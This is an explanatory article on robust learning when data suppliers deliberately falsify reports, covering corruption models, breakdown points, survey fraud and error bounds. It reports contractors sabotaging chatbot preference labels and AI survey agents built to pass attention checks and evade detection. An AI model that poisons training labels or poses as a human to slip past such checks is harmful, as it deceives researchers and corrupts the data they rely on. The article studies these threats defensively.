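# Robust learning when data suppliers deliberately falsify their reports

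## Why false reports differ from random errors

Robust learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with partly wrong data. Many of its methods were developed for accidental errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or a reading from a faulty sensor. But much of the data that learning systems use comes from people and organisations with a stake in what they report, and some of them knowingly report falsehoods. A method that handles accidental errors well can fail badly when a small number of suppliers lie.

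### Records, labels and reporters

A training record is one item of data from which a system learns. Often it has two parts, an input and a label, which is the answer attached to the input. For example, the input might be a photograph of a skin mark and the label the word "benign". Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, write a labelled example as a pair (x, b), where x is the object and b is either 0 or 1. Other records are single numbers, such as a rating out of ten. An estimator is a rule that turns a set of records into one quantity, such as an average. A predictor is a rule that takes a new input and guesses its label, and training means using the records to choose a predictor. The learner is whoever runs the estimator or does the training.

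A reporter is a person, organisation or AI system that supplies data which the learner cannot fully check. Companies pay raters to compare a chatbot's answers. Users rate and vote, survey respondents answer questions, and firms report their own emissions or accidents. In shared training, hospitals or phone owners each train on their own data and send in only the result, so the learner never sees the records. Software can also be a reporter, as when a chatbot fills in a survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found little sign of this so far, though two of the study's authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents. An outside researcher who praised the study thought coordinated fraud by humans was the broader problem.

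A falsified report is one that its supplier knows to be untrue. Someone who misreads the question and gives a wrong answer has made an honest mistake. Both usually appear in the learner's data only as a wrong number in a column.

### One thousand reporters

Suppose 1,000 people rate something, and the learner wants to know what honest people think of it. 900 people answer honestly, and their answers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds fall between 5 and 7. The other 100 give wrong answers.

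If those 100 err by accident and symmetrically, with half answering 2 and half answering 10, the errors cancel and the mean stays at 6. If all 100 say 10, the mean rises to (900 × 6 + 100 × 10) / 1,000 = 6.4. The median, which is the middle answer when all 1,000 are sorted, rises only to about 6.14, because the 100 false answers are at the top of the list and the middle falls at the 500th of the 900 honest answers. If the scale had no upper limit and the 100 said 1,000, the mean would jump to 105.4, far above anything an honest person said. The median would still be about 6.14, because it depends on how many answers are above it, not on how far above it they are.

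So false reports can share a direction. This does not even require a plot. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) found that bogus respondents made up about 4% to 7% of widely used opt-in samples, in which people sign themselves up and nobody draws them at random. Pew Research Center counted a respondent as bogus who claimed to live outside the United States, took the survey several times, gave several answers that had nothing to do with the question, or approved of whatever the question was about. These people did not scatter evenly; they leaned towards positive answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Bogus respondents bias poll results, not merely add noise*, 74% of those who gave several irrelevant answers said they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Respondents with these warning signs also backed the 2010 health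 care law far more than other people did. That is an odd pairing as politics. It makes better sense as a habit of clicking "approve", and it pushed up the published figures all the same. (Pew inferred bad faith from patterns in the answers, so a few of the people it flagged may merely have been confused.)

False reports especially distort estimates of rare answers. If 1% of honest respondents hold some belief and 5% of the sample says yes to everything, the poll's estimate will be about 6%. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the statement to young Americans in a survey with random selection, 3% agreed. Bogus respondents would be expected to produce a gap in this direction, but they may not account for all of it, because the surveys also differed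 in other ways.

Liars can also choose their answers after they learn how the learner will use them. Suppose the learner throws out every rating more than three points from the median. This removes accidental ratings of 1,000, but it doesn't remove the ratings of 100 people who know the cutoff and say 9, and the mean of the remaining ratings is about 6.3. Kearns and Li assume an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule the learner is trying to find, the distribution of the honest data and the internal state of the learning algorithm. At first the adversary can't see the algorithm's future coin flips or the examples still to come, but Kearns and Li then show that their results hold even if it can. Few real liars know so much, but the assumption is useful because a method that works against such an adversary does not depend on secrecy.

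Collecting more data usually reduces noise, but it does not remove the error caused by deliberate false reports. If each accidental error is equally likely to be a report of 2 or 10, the mean is typically off by about 0.05 with 1,000 reporters and by about 0.005 with 100,000 in the same proportions. If the wrong tenth all report 10 instead, the mean is 6.4 at both sample sizes, and the median settles at 6.14. The extra data only increases confidence in the wrong figure. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that better estimators reduce this error but cannot make it vanish as the data grow.

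Honest errors can also share a direction. If the wording of a question misleads people, it probably misleads most of them the same way, and more data will not help. But honest people, unlike liars, do not adjust their mistakes to the learner's method. A guarantee that holds against the worst choice of 100 wrong answers also covers any 100 honest mistakes, however lopsided, while one that assumes independent, symmetric errors covers neither lies nor the mistakes caused by a misleading question.

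### Models of corruption

Proving anything about a method requires stating what the wrong records may look like. The central quantity is the corrupted fraction ε (epsilon), the share of records that may be false, which is 0.1 in the example. Most guarantees take ε as given. It is a share of records rather than people, so fifty false records from one person count as fifty.

The mildest of the standard models is random label noise. Every input stays as it was, and chance flips each label with some fixed probability η (eta) below one half, independently of everything else. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, showed that a learner with enough examples can then simply choose the rule that agrees with the most records. A line of algebra shows why. Take a rule that is wrong on a share e of inputs. It disagrees with a record either when the rule is wrong and the label is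 intact, or when the rule is right and chance has flipped the label. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

If each label is flipped at random with probability η, a rule that is wrong on a fraction e of inputs disagrees with an expected fraction η + e(1 − 2η) of the records. For the true rule, e is zero and the rate is η. Every other rule has a higher rate as long as η is below one half. With 10% of labels flipped, the true rule disagrees with 10% of the records, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of inputs disagrees with 18%.

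If an adversary instead chooses which 10% of the labels to flip, and flips exactly those where the two rules differ, the wrong rule fits every record and the true rule misses a tenth of them. A learner who picks the best fit then picks the wrong rule, even though the number of false labels has not changed. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, draw the same contrast in general terms. Many efficient algorithms can learn to any desired accuracy despite random flips at any rate safely below one half, whereas in several adversarial models the noise rate sets a minimum error.

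A falsification that changes only the answer attached to a record is called a label flip. A rater who judges answers picked by the company can only flip labels, but a firm that files its own accident reports can invent the whole record. In *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) study how to fit a linear formula to data when an adversary can replace both the inputs and the responses. They criticise earlier methods as restrictive for handling only false responses.

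Additive contamination mixes false records in with the honest ones and leaves every honest record in place. In symbols, the learner's data come from the mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN,

where X is the honest distribution and N is any distribution the adversary likes. The 100 people who say 10 are an instance of it. No choice of N with ε = 0.1 can push the median above roughly 6.14, given plenty of reporters, since the most the false answers can do is to lie all on one side.

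Oblivious contamination lets the adversary remove honest data as well as add false data. The adversary replaces X with another distribution Y, but no event's probability may change by more than ε. (Statisticians call the largest such change the total variation distance.) The contamination is called "oblivious" because the adversary must choose Y before anyone draws the sample. Suppose a seller persuades the least satisfied tenth of his customers not to leave reviews and replaces their reviews with invented tens. The median review is then about 6.25, which is nearly twice the damage possible under the additive model with the same ε. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the oblivious model is strictly stronger than the additive one.

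Under adaptive contamination, the adversary sees all n records before replacing up to εn of them with anything. This extra knowledge hardly matters for the median of 1,000 ratings, but it is decisive for some other procedures. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give the example of a test that counts the ones in a long series of fair coin flips and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. An adversary who must act before the flips can barely alter the chance of acceptance, but one who sees the count can always force acceptance by changing at most fifty flips, a vanishing fraction of a long series. The example is artificial, and Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a learner can cancel the adaptive adversary's advantage by collecting polynomially more data.

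A guarantee against a stronger adversary also holds against a weaker one at the same ε, apart from small chance variation in the number of false records. A guarantee against a weaker adversary may not hold against a stronger one, so readers need to know which model a claim of robustness assumes. Statisticians call the adaptive model strong contamination, and learning theorists call it nasty noise. Computer security researchers use "data poisoning" for the version in which the adversary sees the sample but can only add records to it.

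Research on robustness began with faulty data rather than deliberate lies. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992; first published in 1964) studied normal data with contamination and found that the most robust estimators lie between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits it with the first general mathematical account of what it means for a statistical model to be only approximately valid. In 1985, Leslie Valiant introduced malicious errors to learning theory. In his model, an adversary gains control of each example with a fixed, independent probability and may replace it with anything. Kearns and Li developed the idea with faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment in mind. They assumed the worst case because they saw no good reason to expect errors to be well behaved.

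### The breakdown point

Statisticians often compare estimators by their breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1968. It is the smallest fraction of the data that, if corrupted, can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For a sample of n records, Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, define it as k/n, where k is the smallest number of records an adversary must alter to do this. The median has a breakdown point of one half, while the mean's is only 1/n, because on an unbounded scale one person in 1,000 can move the mean any distance by reporting a large enough number.

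No estimator that moves along with the data, rising by 5 when every answer rises by 5, can withstand the falsification of half the answers. Davies and Gather illustrate this limit with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and the same three with a large amount λ added to each. Either trio could be the honest one, and the numbers don't show which. As λ grows, the estimate must end up very far from at least one of them.

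The breakdown point can miss the damage that false reports do to ratings and votes. Davies and Gather observe that an estimator can have a breakdown point of 1 if the learner knows in advance the range in which the truth must lie. On a scale from 1 to 10, no lie can send even the mean to infinity, so this measure detects no problem with the mean, although 100 liars moved it by 0.4. In the table, honest answers are centred on 6 as before, and a growing share of the reporters falsely say 10.

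| Share who falsely say 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.40 | 6.14 |
| 20% | 6.80 | 6.32 |
| 30% | 7.20 | 6.57 |
| 40% | 7.60 | 6.97 |
| 49% | 7.96 | 8.06 |

Every row is below the median's breakdown point, but the median's error grows from 0.14 to more than 2, and in the last row it is larger than the mean's. A high breakdown point rules out total failure, but the size of any lesser error has to be calculated separately, and on a bounded scale that size is what matters.

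### Reporters who lie only when it pays

The adversary in these models has a fixed budget of false records and aims to cause the largest possible error. Many real reporters don't have that aim. A strategic reporter lies only when doing so serves their own goal.

Suppose 1,000 raters give scores from 1 to 10, and their real opinions are distributed as in the example, centred on 6. Each wants the published mean to be as close as possible to their own opinion and faces no penalty for lying. Raters whose opinion is above the published mean then do best to report 10, and those below it do best to report 1. The mean settles at about 5.9, where the two groups' reports balance. Almost every report is false, so ε is close to 1 and guarantees that assume a small corrupted fraction don't apply. Yet the mean is off by only about 0.1, compared with 0.4 when 100 liars all pushed it in the same direction.

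The number of false reports is a poor guide to the damage that strategic reporters do. Counting them also treats that number as fixed, although the learner can influence it. Whether someone gains by lying depends on the rule that turns reports into results, and some rules remove the motive altogether. Choosing such a rule works only on people whose motives the learner has understood. Worst-case models are suited to a saboteur who will accept any loss to spoil the result.

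Some strategic reporters do not care about the result. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the survey researcher Leib Litman found a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money, including online groups where people share advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. These people gain nothing by moving the published average, so a rule that removes the benefit of moving it does not change their motive. They respond to the payment and to how much the payer checks before paying.

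## Deciding what reporters can falsify and how many of them do

A learner who wants a guarantee against lies must first decide which lies are possible. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Can a reporter change only the label, or the whole record?
2. Do the liars want to spoil the result, or to gain something for themselves?
3. Do they act alone or together?
4. Does the limit on falsification apply to records or to people?
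5. Do the liars choose their false records before or after seeing other people's data?

The answers determine which model of corruption applies, but not the size of ε, which the learner has to estimate, usually from poor evidence.

### What a reporter can change, and why

Blanc and Valiant describe an adversary by a cost function ρ. Changing record x into record y costs ρ(x, y), leaving a record alone costs nothing, and the average cost over all n records may not exceed 1. If every change costs 1/ε, the adversary can make up to εn changes, which is the usual limit. An infinite cost rules a change out. For example, every change to an input has infinite cost when raters can only flip labels, and every change except deletion has infinite cost when a seller can suppress reviews but can't write any.

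A reporter's job usually determines what they can falsify. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the chatbot's responses. A dishonest contractor can only flip labels when rating but can write anything in a critique. A survey respondent has even more freedom and can invent an age, a home state and matching opinions.

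Motive affects how much harm each false label does. One contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose between responses at random or deliberately chose the worst one. If honest raters always pick the better of two answers and a tenth of raters choose at random, 95% of the labels are still right. If that tenth always choose the worse answer instead, 90% are right. A worst-case guarantee at ε = 0.1 covers both cases.

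Most of the cheating in Cox's article involved contractors using AI to do their work for them. One who lost the job over it said they had "needed a little boost". A label made this way misrepresents the contractor's own judgement, though it may well match what an honest rater would have chosen. But many contractors use the same few chatbots, so their labels share the chatbots' biases and their errors are correlated, as they would be if the contractors had colluded.

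### People who lie together

Worst-case models already allow for collusion, because they assume a single adversary picks all the false records. A guarantee at ε = 0.1 therefore holds whether or not the lying reporters coordinate. Collusion matters more when estimating how large ε could be.

Suppose each of 200 reporters lies with probability 5%, independently of the others. The expected number of liars is 10, and the chance of 20 or more is well under 1%. Now suppose the 200 come from ten agencies of 20 people each, and each agency is corrupt as a whole with probability 5%. The expected number of liars is still 10, but the chance of at least 20 is now 40%, and the chance of at least 40 is about 9%. A learner who allowed for ε = 0.1 (20 liars) would be safe in the first case but would have about a 9% chance of being badly wrong in the second.

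Falsification can involve a whole agency. Op4G and Slice, two American market research companies, sold clients survey answers from panels of respondents. According to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, conspirators at the companies decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating answers, and by early 2025 the companies had billed over $10 million for work that included fabricated data. In the later years, false data brought in about 90% of revenue. Hired helpers filled in surveys for a small fee, some conspirators filled in large numbers themselves, and they all shared instructions for avoiding detection. *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy*, from the same office, names eight people. Several have since pleaded guilty, and the charges against the others remain allegations. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million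 dollar fraud scheme* puts the number of alleged victims at 64 or more, including Google, a children's hospital and several universities.

Each of these companies was a single reporter to its clients, so someone who bought 1,000 completed surveys from Slice had 1,000 records from one reporter. The 90% is a share of revenue and doesn't give ε for any particular client, but it's far above the few per cent that most robust methods are designed for.

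### A limit on records or on people

ε is the fraction of records that come from liars. It can be much larger than the fraction of reporters who lie, because in most open systems a few people contribute a great deal. Suppose 200 reporters supply 10,000 records, and five of the 200 lie. The liars make up only 0.025 of the reporters, but if they supply 600 records each, they account for 3,000 of the 10,000 records, and ε is 0.30.

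In the earlier example of ratings centred on 6, false answers of 10 move the median by about 0.03 at ε = 0.025 and by 0.57 at ε = 0.30. If a learner planned for ε = 0.025 and the true value is 0.30, its guarantee doesn't apply.

One remedy is to cap the number of records per person. The other 195 reporters supplied 7,000 records, or about 36 each. If they all supplied roughly that many, a cap of 40 removes none of their records and cuts the five liars to 200, so ε falls to 200/7,200, or about 0.028. The learner can instead reduce each person's records to a single figure, such as their median rating, and take the median of the 200 figures. Each person then counts as one record, and ε really is 0.025. This only makes sense when everyone has rated the same sort of thing. Both remedies can lose useful data. If the five heavy contributors turn out to be honest, the cap has thrown away 2,800 good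 records.

A cap also works only as well as the learner can tell people apart. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trade in worker accounts, so one person may control several accounts and exceed a limit set per account. If each of the five liars controls 15 accounts, a cap of 40 records per account lets all 3,000 false records through. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a study of 928 participants on the survey platform Prolific in 2025, reports that participants whose keystrokes suggested outsourced answers were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. This could be a sign of one person using several accounts and is a reason to look closer, but people at the same university or in the same family may also share a location.

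### Before or after seeing the data

Whether liars can see other people's data depends on the setting. Anyone can read the reviews on a public site, and a survey company sees every answer it passes on, but a lone contractor usually sees only their own tasks. Two theoretical results on how much this matters seem contradictory at first.

Blanc and Valiant use extra data to cancel the adaptive adversary's advantage. They start with any procedure that works on n records against an adversary who hasn't seen the sample. The learner collects a much larger sample of m records, which the adversary sees and corrupts, and then runs the procedure on n records drawn at random from the m. The adversary doesn't know which records the learner will use. In the earlier coin-flip example, the adversary can no longer force the count of ones to be a multiple of 100 if the learner counts them in a random subset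 of a far longer series.

The proof needs m to be of the order of

n⁴ (ln k)² / δ⁴,

where k is the largest number of values that the adversary can turn a single record into, and δ is the tolerated difference: no test of the procedure's output can separate the two situations with an advantage of more than δ. With n = 1,000, yes-or-no labels (k = 2) and δ = 0.1, the formula comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵ records, times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Nobody will collect that. The bound shows that extra data can always buy off the adversary's knowledge, and it may greatly overstate the amount needed for any particular procedure. The restriction to finitely many possible values matters as well. Blanc and Valiant cite a later construction, with infinitely many possible records, in which a finite sample is enough against oblivious additive contamination and no finite sample is enough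 against the adaptive kind.

Blanc and colleagues showed in 2022 that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages over the whole distribution, need no extra data. They noted that, to their knowledge, every algorithm proven to resist adversarial noise could be written in this form.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a task where the adversary's knowledge does cost something. Each record contains d measurements that follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The learner only wants to decide whether the true mean is zero or lies at least a distance α from it. With honest data this takes about √d/α² records, far fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the mean itself. Against an adaptive adversary the test needs about

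max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴)

records, and against an oblivious one about

max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3) ε^(2/3) / α^(8/3), dε/α²)).

With a million measurements per record, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, these formulas give:

| Task | Records needed (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Test the mean, honest data | 100,000 |
| Test the mean, oblivious adversary | 215,000 |
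| Test the mean, adaptive adversary | 1,000,000 |
| Estimate the mean, either adversary | 100,000,000 |

The gap between the two adversaries widens as d grows, up to a factor of 1/ε, which is 100 here. The simplest test, which adds up all the records and checks the length of the sum, shows why. In a space with a million dimensions, a false record chosen without seeing the honest ones is almost perpendicular to their sum and barely changes its length. An adversary who has seen the honest records can point a false one along their sum, and a single such record, no longer than an ordinary one, can make the test give the wrong answer.

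Both results hold because "equivalent" in Blanc and Valiant's theorem means that the same tasks are possible, with the sample allowed to grow from n to something like n⁴. The separation that Canonne and colleagues proved is well within that limit. Blanc and Valiant cite it as proof that some growth is unavoidable, in the form of a testing task that takes n records against an oblivious adversary and roughly n^(4/3) against an adaptive one. They also give their own example, in which a learner estimates how many different values a distribution takes, knowing that all are equally likely and that there are at most a million. The learner can estimate the number from repeats in the sample, and a sample of around 1,000 is enough to see some. But an adversary who sees the sample can delete the few repeats, and the learner then needs a sample of around a million (again up to logarithmic factors).

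Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data doesn't give much more robustness than public data. For most of this subject, the second view seems safer to assume. Canonne and colleagues report no gap for estimating a mean, and apparently none for fitting a linear formula. They also give strong evidence that the gap in testing disappears when the test must run in a reasonable time, because every fast test seems to need the larger sample even against the weaker adversary. So a learner who is estimating something usually loses little by assuming the adaptive model. The choice of model matters more to a learner with a fixed amount of data and a delicate yes-or-no question about it.

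### Reporters with different rates of falsification

Learners often know that some records are more likely to be false than others, but a single ε cannot represent this. For example, answers from a vetted panel are probably false less often than answers from an open website. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each record i its own probability λᵢ (lambda) of being false and study how the best estimator uses these probabilities.

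For averages of bounded data, the answer is pleasingly crude. Choose a threshold t, throw away every record whose λᵢ is above t, and average the rest. If N(t) records survive and no honest record is further than r from the centre of the scale, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

r² (1/N(t) + t²).

The first term is sampling noise, which grows as the learner discards records, and the second is the damage false records can do. The best t balances the two, and no other estimator improves on the result by more than a constant factor.

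Suppose the vetted panel supplies 1,000 records with λ = 0.02 and the website supplies 9,000 with λ = 0.30. Keeping only the panel's records gives 1/1,000 + 0.0004 = 0.0014. Keeping everything gives 1/10,000 + 0.09 = 0.0901, about 64 times as much, so the learner does better to discard the website's records, which are nine tenths of the data. If the panel had supplied only ten records, the sums would be 0.1004 for the panel alone and 0.0901 for everything, and it would be slightly better to keep everything.

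The results still hold if the learner knows each rate only to within a constant factor. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from past performance. This is reasonable for a hospital with careless record-keeping, but a deliberate liar can report honestly until the learner assigns them a low λ, which makes their later lies count for more.

The model also assumes that chance decides separately for each record whether it is false. The adversary may coordinate the false records freely and base them on the honest ones, but the number of false records stays close to its expected value. The independence assumption fails for the five heavy contributors, each of whom falsifies 600 records or none, and for an agency like Slice. In those cases the learner should treat each person or agency as the unit and consider how many units might be false at once.

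### Field evidence on false labels

The evidence on falsified labels for commercial AI comes mainly from journalists and doesn't include a rate. Cox saw internal documents and interviewed three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, such projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The practice therefore exists, but Cox's article doesn't establish how many labels the dismissed contractors had supplied or whether anyone discarded them.

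The reviewer instructions in those documents are also relevant to ε. Reviewers check other contractors' work for AI use, but they are not allowed to use automatic detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. They also must not explain their suspicions, because people who know the signs can hide them. This procedure mostly catches careless cheats, and it probably also leads to false accusations, since many honest people work fast and use dashes often.

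The contractor who sometimes chose the worst answers is one anonymous person, and Cox doesn't say that any of the sabotage took place on OpenAI's projects. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which retells Cox's article, quotes the contractor as doubting that it made much difference, given that hundreds of other people were also rating results. The contractor would be right if hundreds of people rated each pair of answers and the majority decided. If each pair gets only one or two ratings, every false rating enters the training data, and the effect depends on the saboteur's share of all the labels.

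Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 report by the magazine Inc. on an earlier case at Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Inc. obtained internal documents about a programme in which supposed experts helped to train Google's AI systems. According to those documents, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot. A former manager said the company had once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Former contractors said many spammers got paid anyway and some came back after being caught.

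A Scale AI spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts partly concern different quantities, since Inc.'s sources described what contributors submitted and Scale AI's defence is about what Google received. Both could be true if the filtering worked. The relevant ε for Google is the share of false records after filtering, which neither side published.

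### Attention checks and AI respondents

Better numbers are available for surveys, because researchers can run experiments on them. The usual defence is the attention check, a question with an obvious required answer, such as "select 'strongly agree' to show that you are reading this". This was a sensible way to catch bored humans. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that took on a made-up identity, remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood, the political scientist at Dartmouth College who built it, concluded that a coherent answer is no longer evidence of a human. He thought that AI fraud was probably occurring outside the laboratory, but said that nobody had a precise measure of its extent.

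Prolific, which also sells checks on survey respondents, then ran its own test. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) describes five AI agents that each took a survey 25 times, including one that Prolific's engineers had designed to avoid detection. The company's new check, which looks for signs of an automated environment and ignores the content of the answers, caught all 125 AI-completed surveys. Retraction Watch reports that it wrongly flagged none of 124 humans. Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. A third author once advised the company. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the study, objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't made the check available. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in turn that he withheld his code. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild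 used to advise Prolific. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

The two experiments agree more than the dispute suggests. Westwood tested conventional checks, which Gordon also found weak. In Gordon's experiment, attention checks caught only 32% of the AI agents and failed 14% of the humans. Suppose 10% of respondents are AI agents and the learner removes everyone who fails. At Gordon's rates, 6.8% of the original sample are agents who pass and 77.4% are humans who pass, so the agents' share falls only from 10% to about 8.1%. If the agents pass as often as Westwood's did, their share rises to 11.4%, because almost everyone removed is human.

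The experiments don't measure how many AI agents are taking surveys now. Rothschild and colleagues rightly distinguish between a human who pastes in some AI answers, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it a link, and an agent that survives unaided on a platform that tracks identities over time. Gordon later led a study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Prolific's check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else, and the flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of chatbots. A rival preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests on seven platforms, against 2.4% of humans tested in person. The studies used different tests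 and different sets of platforms, so neither refutes the other, but a learner would get a very different ε depending on which study it used.

Humans who use chatbots for some of their answers seem to be much more common. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, about 9% of participants submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants did up to 1.5 standard deviations better on the tasks than the others, so a filter that removes poor work would have kept them. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions in their laboratory's studies. They also cite an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used AI after being asked not to. Stanford Graduate School of Business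 describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third admitted to using chatbots in some of their survey work.

That last figure is a share of people and covers anything they have ever done on the platform. If a third of respondents use a chatbot for one answer in ten, about 3% of answers come from chatbots. Any of these percentages can be used as ε in a formula only if it counts the same unit as the formula does.

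### From a detected rate to a defensible ε

Suppose a check catches a share s of false records and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones. The share of all records that it flags is then

q = sε + f(1 − ε), so ε = (q − f)/(s − f).

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found a q of 0.06 on the platform with the lowest failure rate and an f of 0.024 among people tested in person. If the check catches every AI agent, s is 1 and ε is about 0.037. If it catches only half of them, ε is about 0.076. On the platform with the highest failure rate, q was 0.41, so ε is about 0.40 under the first assumption and 0.81 under the second.

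Setting s to 1 gives the smallest ε that fits the data, so a detected rate, once corrected for false alarms, is a floor. There is no ceiling, because testers measure s on fakes they made themselves and nobody knows s for liars who have not yet been caught. Prolific's 125 out of 125 is good evidence about the five agents tested, but weak evidence about a new one whose designer has studied the check. A check also finds only the kind of lie it looks for. A perfect detector of AI agents would have passed the paid human helpers of Op4G and Slice, who deceived clients for about a decade. The floor depends on f, and distracted people at home may fail more often than people in a laboratory, which would raise f and lower the floor. Without the correction for false alarms, the number of flags can exceed the true number of liars. The Association for Psychological Science mentions a finding that 97%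 of responses came from bots, which the psychologist Justin Sulik thought unrealistic.

The data don't set an upper limit on ε, so it often helps to calculate how large ε would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Canonne and colleagues do something similar in theory, where a learner with a fixed sample size can compute the largest ε that a test tolerates. Suppose 56% of 10,000 survey answers favour product A over product B. If the false answers all favour A and are added to a fair sample of honest ones, the honest share for A is (0.56 − ε)/(1 − ε), which stays above one half as long as ε is below 0.12. If the liars could also replace the answers of people who prefer B, the honest share is 0.56 − ε, which stays above one half only if ε is below 0.06.

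If ε is at the survey platform's floor of 0.037, it is below both limits, and A's lead stands under either model. If a check catches half the fakes, ε is 0.076, and the lead stands only if nobody could keep B's supporters out of the sample. The learner should then look for groups of answers that might all be false. If a single agency supplied 15% of the answers, its dishonesty alone could overturn the result under both models, even if a check had flagged few of its answers. It would be sensible to drop that agency's answers, see whether A still leads, and publish the results with and without them, along with the ε that each can withstand.

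## Estimating an average from partly false data

An average is the simplest thing to learn from reports, such as the typical rating of a product or the mean level of a pollutant. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls mean estimation a prerequisite for understanding essentially any other inference task, and many training methods compute an average over the records at every step. How well a learner can estimate an average despite false reports depends heavily on how many numbers each record contains.

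### One number per record

When each record is a single number, the usual robust choices are the median and the trimmed mean. To compute a trimmed mean, the learner sorts the records, discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest.

In the earlier example of 1,000 ratings, where the mean was 6.40 and the median 6.14, trimming a tenth from each end gives about 6.21. This removes all the false 10s but also the 100 lowest honest answers, without removing any high honest answers to balance them.

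The median works well here because the honest ratings are symmetric. Suppose instead that the learner wants the mean waiting time at a clinic, and that honest waits follow an exponential distribution (many short waits and a few long ones) with a mean of 60 minutes. Even if nobody lies, the median is about 42 minutes. Trimming 10% from each end gives a mean of about 50 minutes, and trimming 1% from each end gives about 58. The trimmed mean is therefore usually the better choice for skewed data, and the learner should trim no more than the corrupted fraction ε requires.

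### The smallest error any method can guarantee

Suppose honest ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth of the records are false under additive contamination, meaning that liars add records but remove none. The honest mean might be 6.00 or 6.28. The bell curves for these two means mostly overlap, and the part of each that rises above the other has an area of about 0.111. The upper outline of the pair, which follows whichever curve is higher at each point, therefore has an area of about 1.111 under it. Multiplying the outline's height by 0.9 reduces that area to 1, so the scaled outline is itself a possible distribution of ratings.

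This distribution can arise whether the honest mean is 6.00 or 6.28. If it is 6.00, the honest records supply 0.9 times the left-hand curve and the false records fill the gap on the right, which has an area of 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.1. If it is 6.28, the honest records supply 0.9 times the right-hand curve and the false records fill the matching gap on the left. The learner receives the same ratings in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be at least 0.14 from one of the two means.

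In general, two such curves whose means differ by Δ have a total variation distance of 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The construction works whenever this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). So no method can guarantee an error smaller than

Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

which is 0.14 at ε = 0.1 and roughly 1.25ε when ε is small. The median attains this limit: with all the false records on one side, the middle record sits exactly this far from the honest mean. If the liars can also replace honest records, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.25, and the median attains that too.

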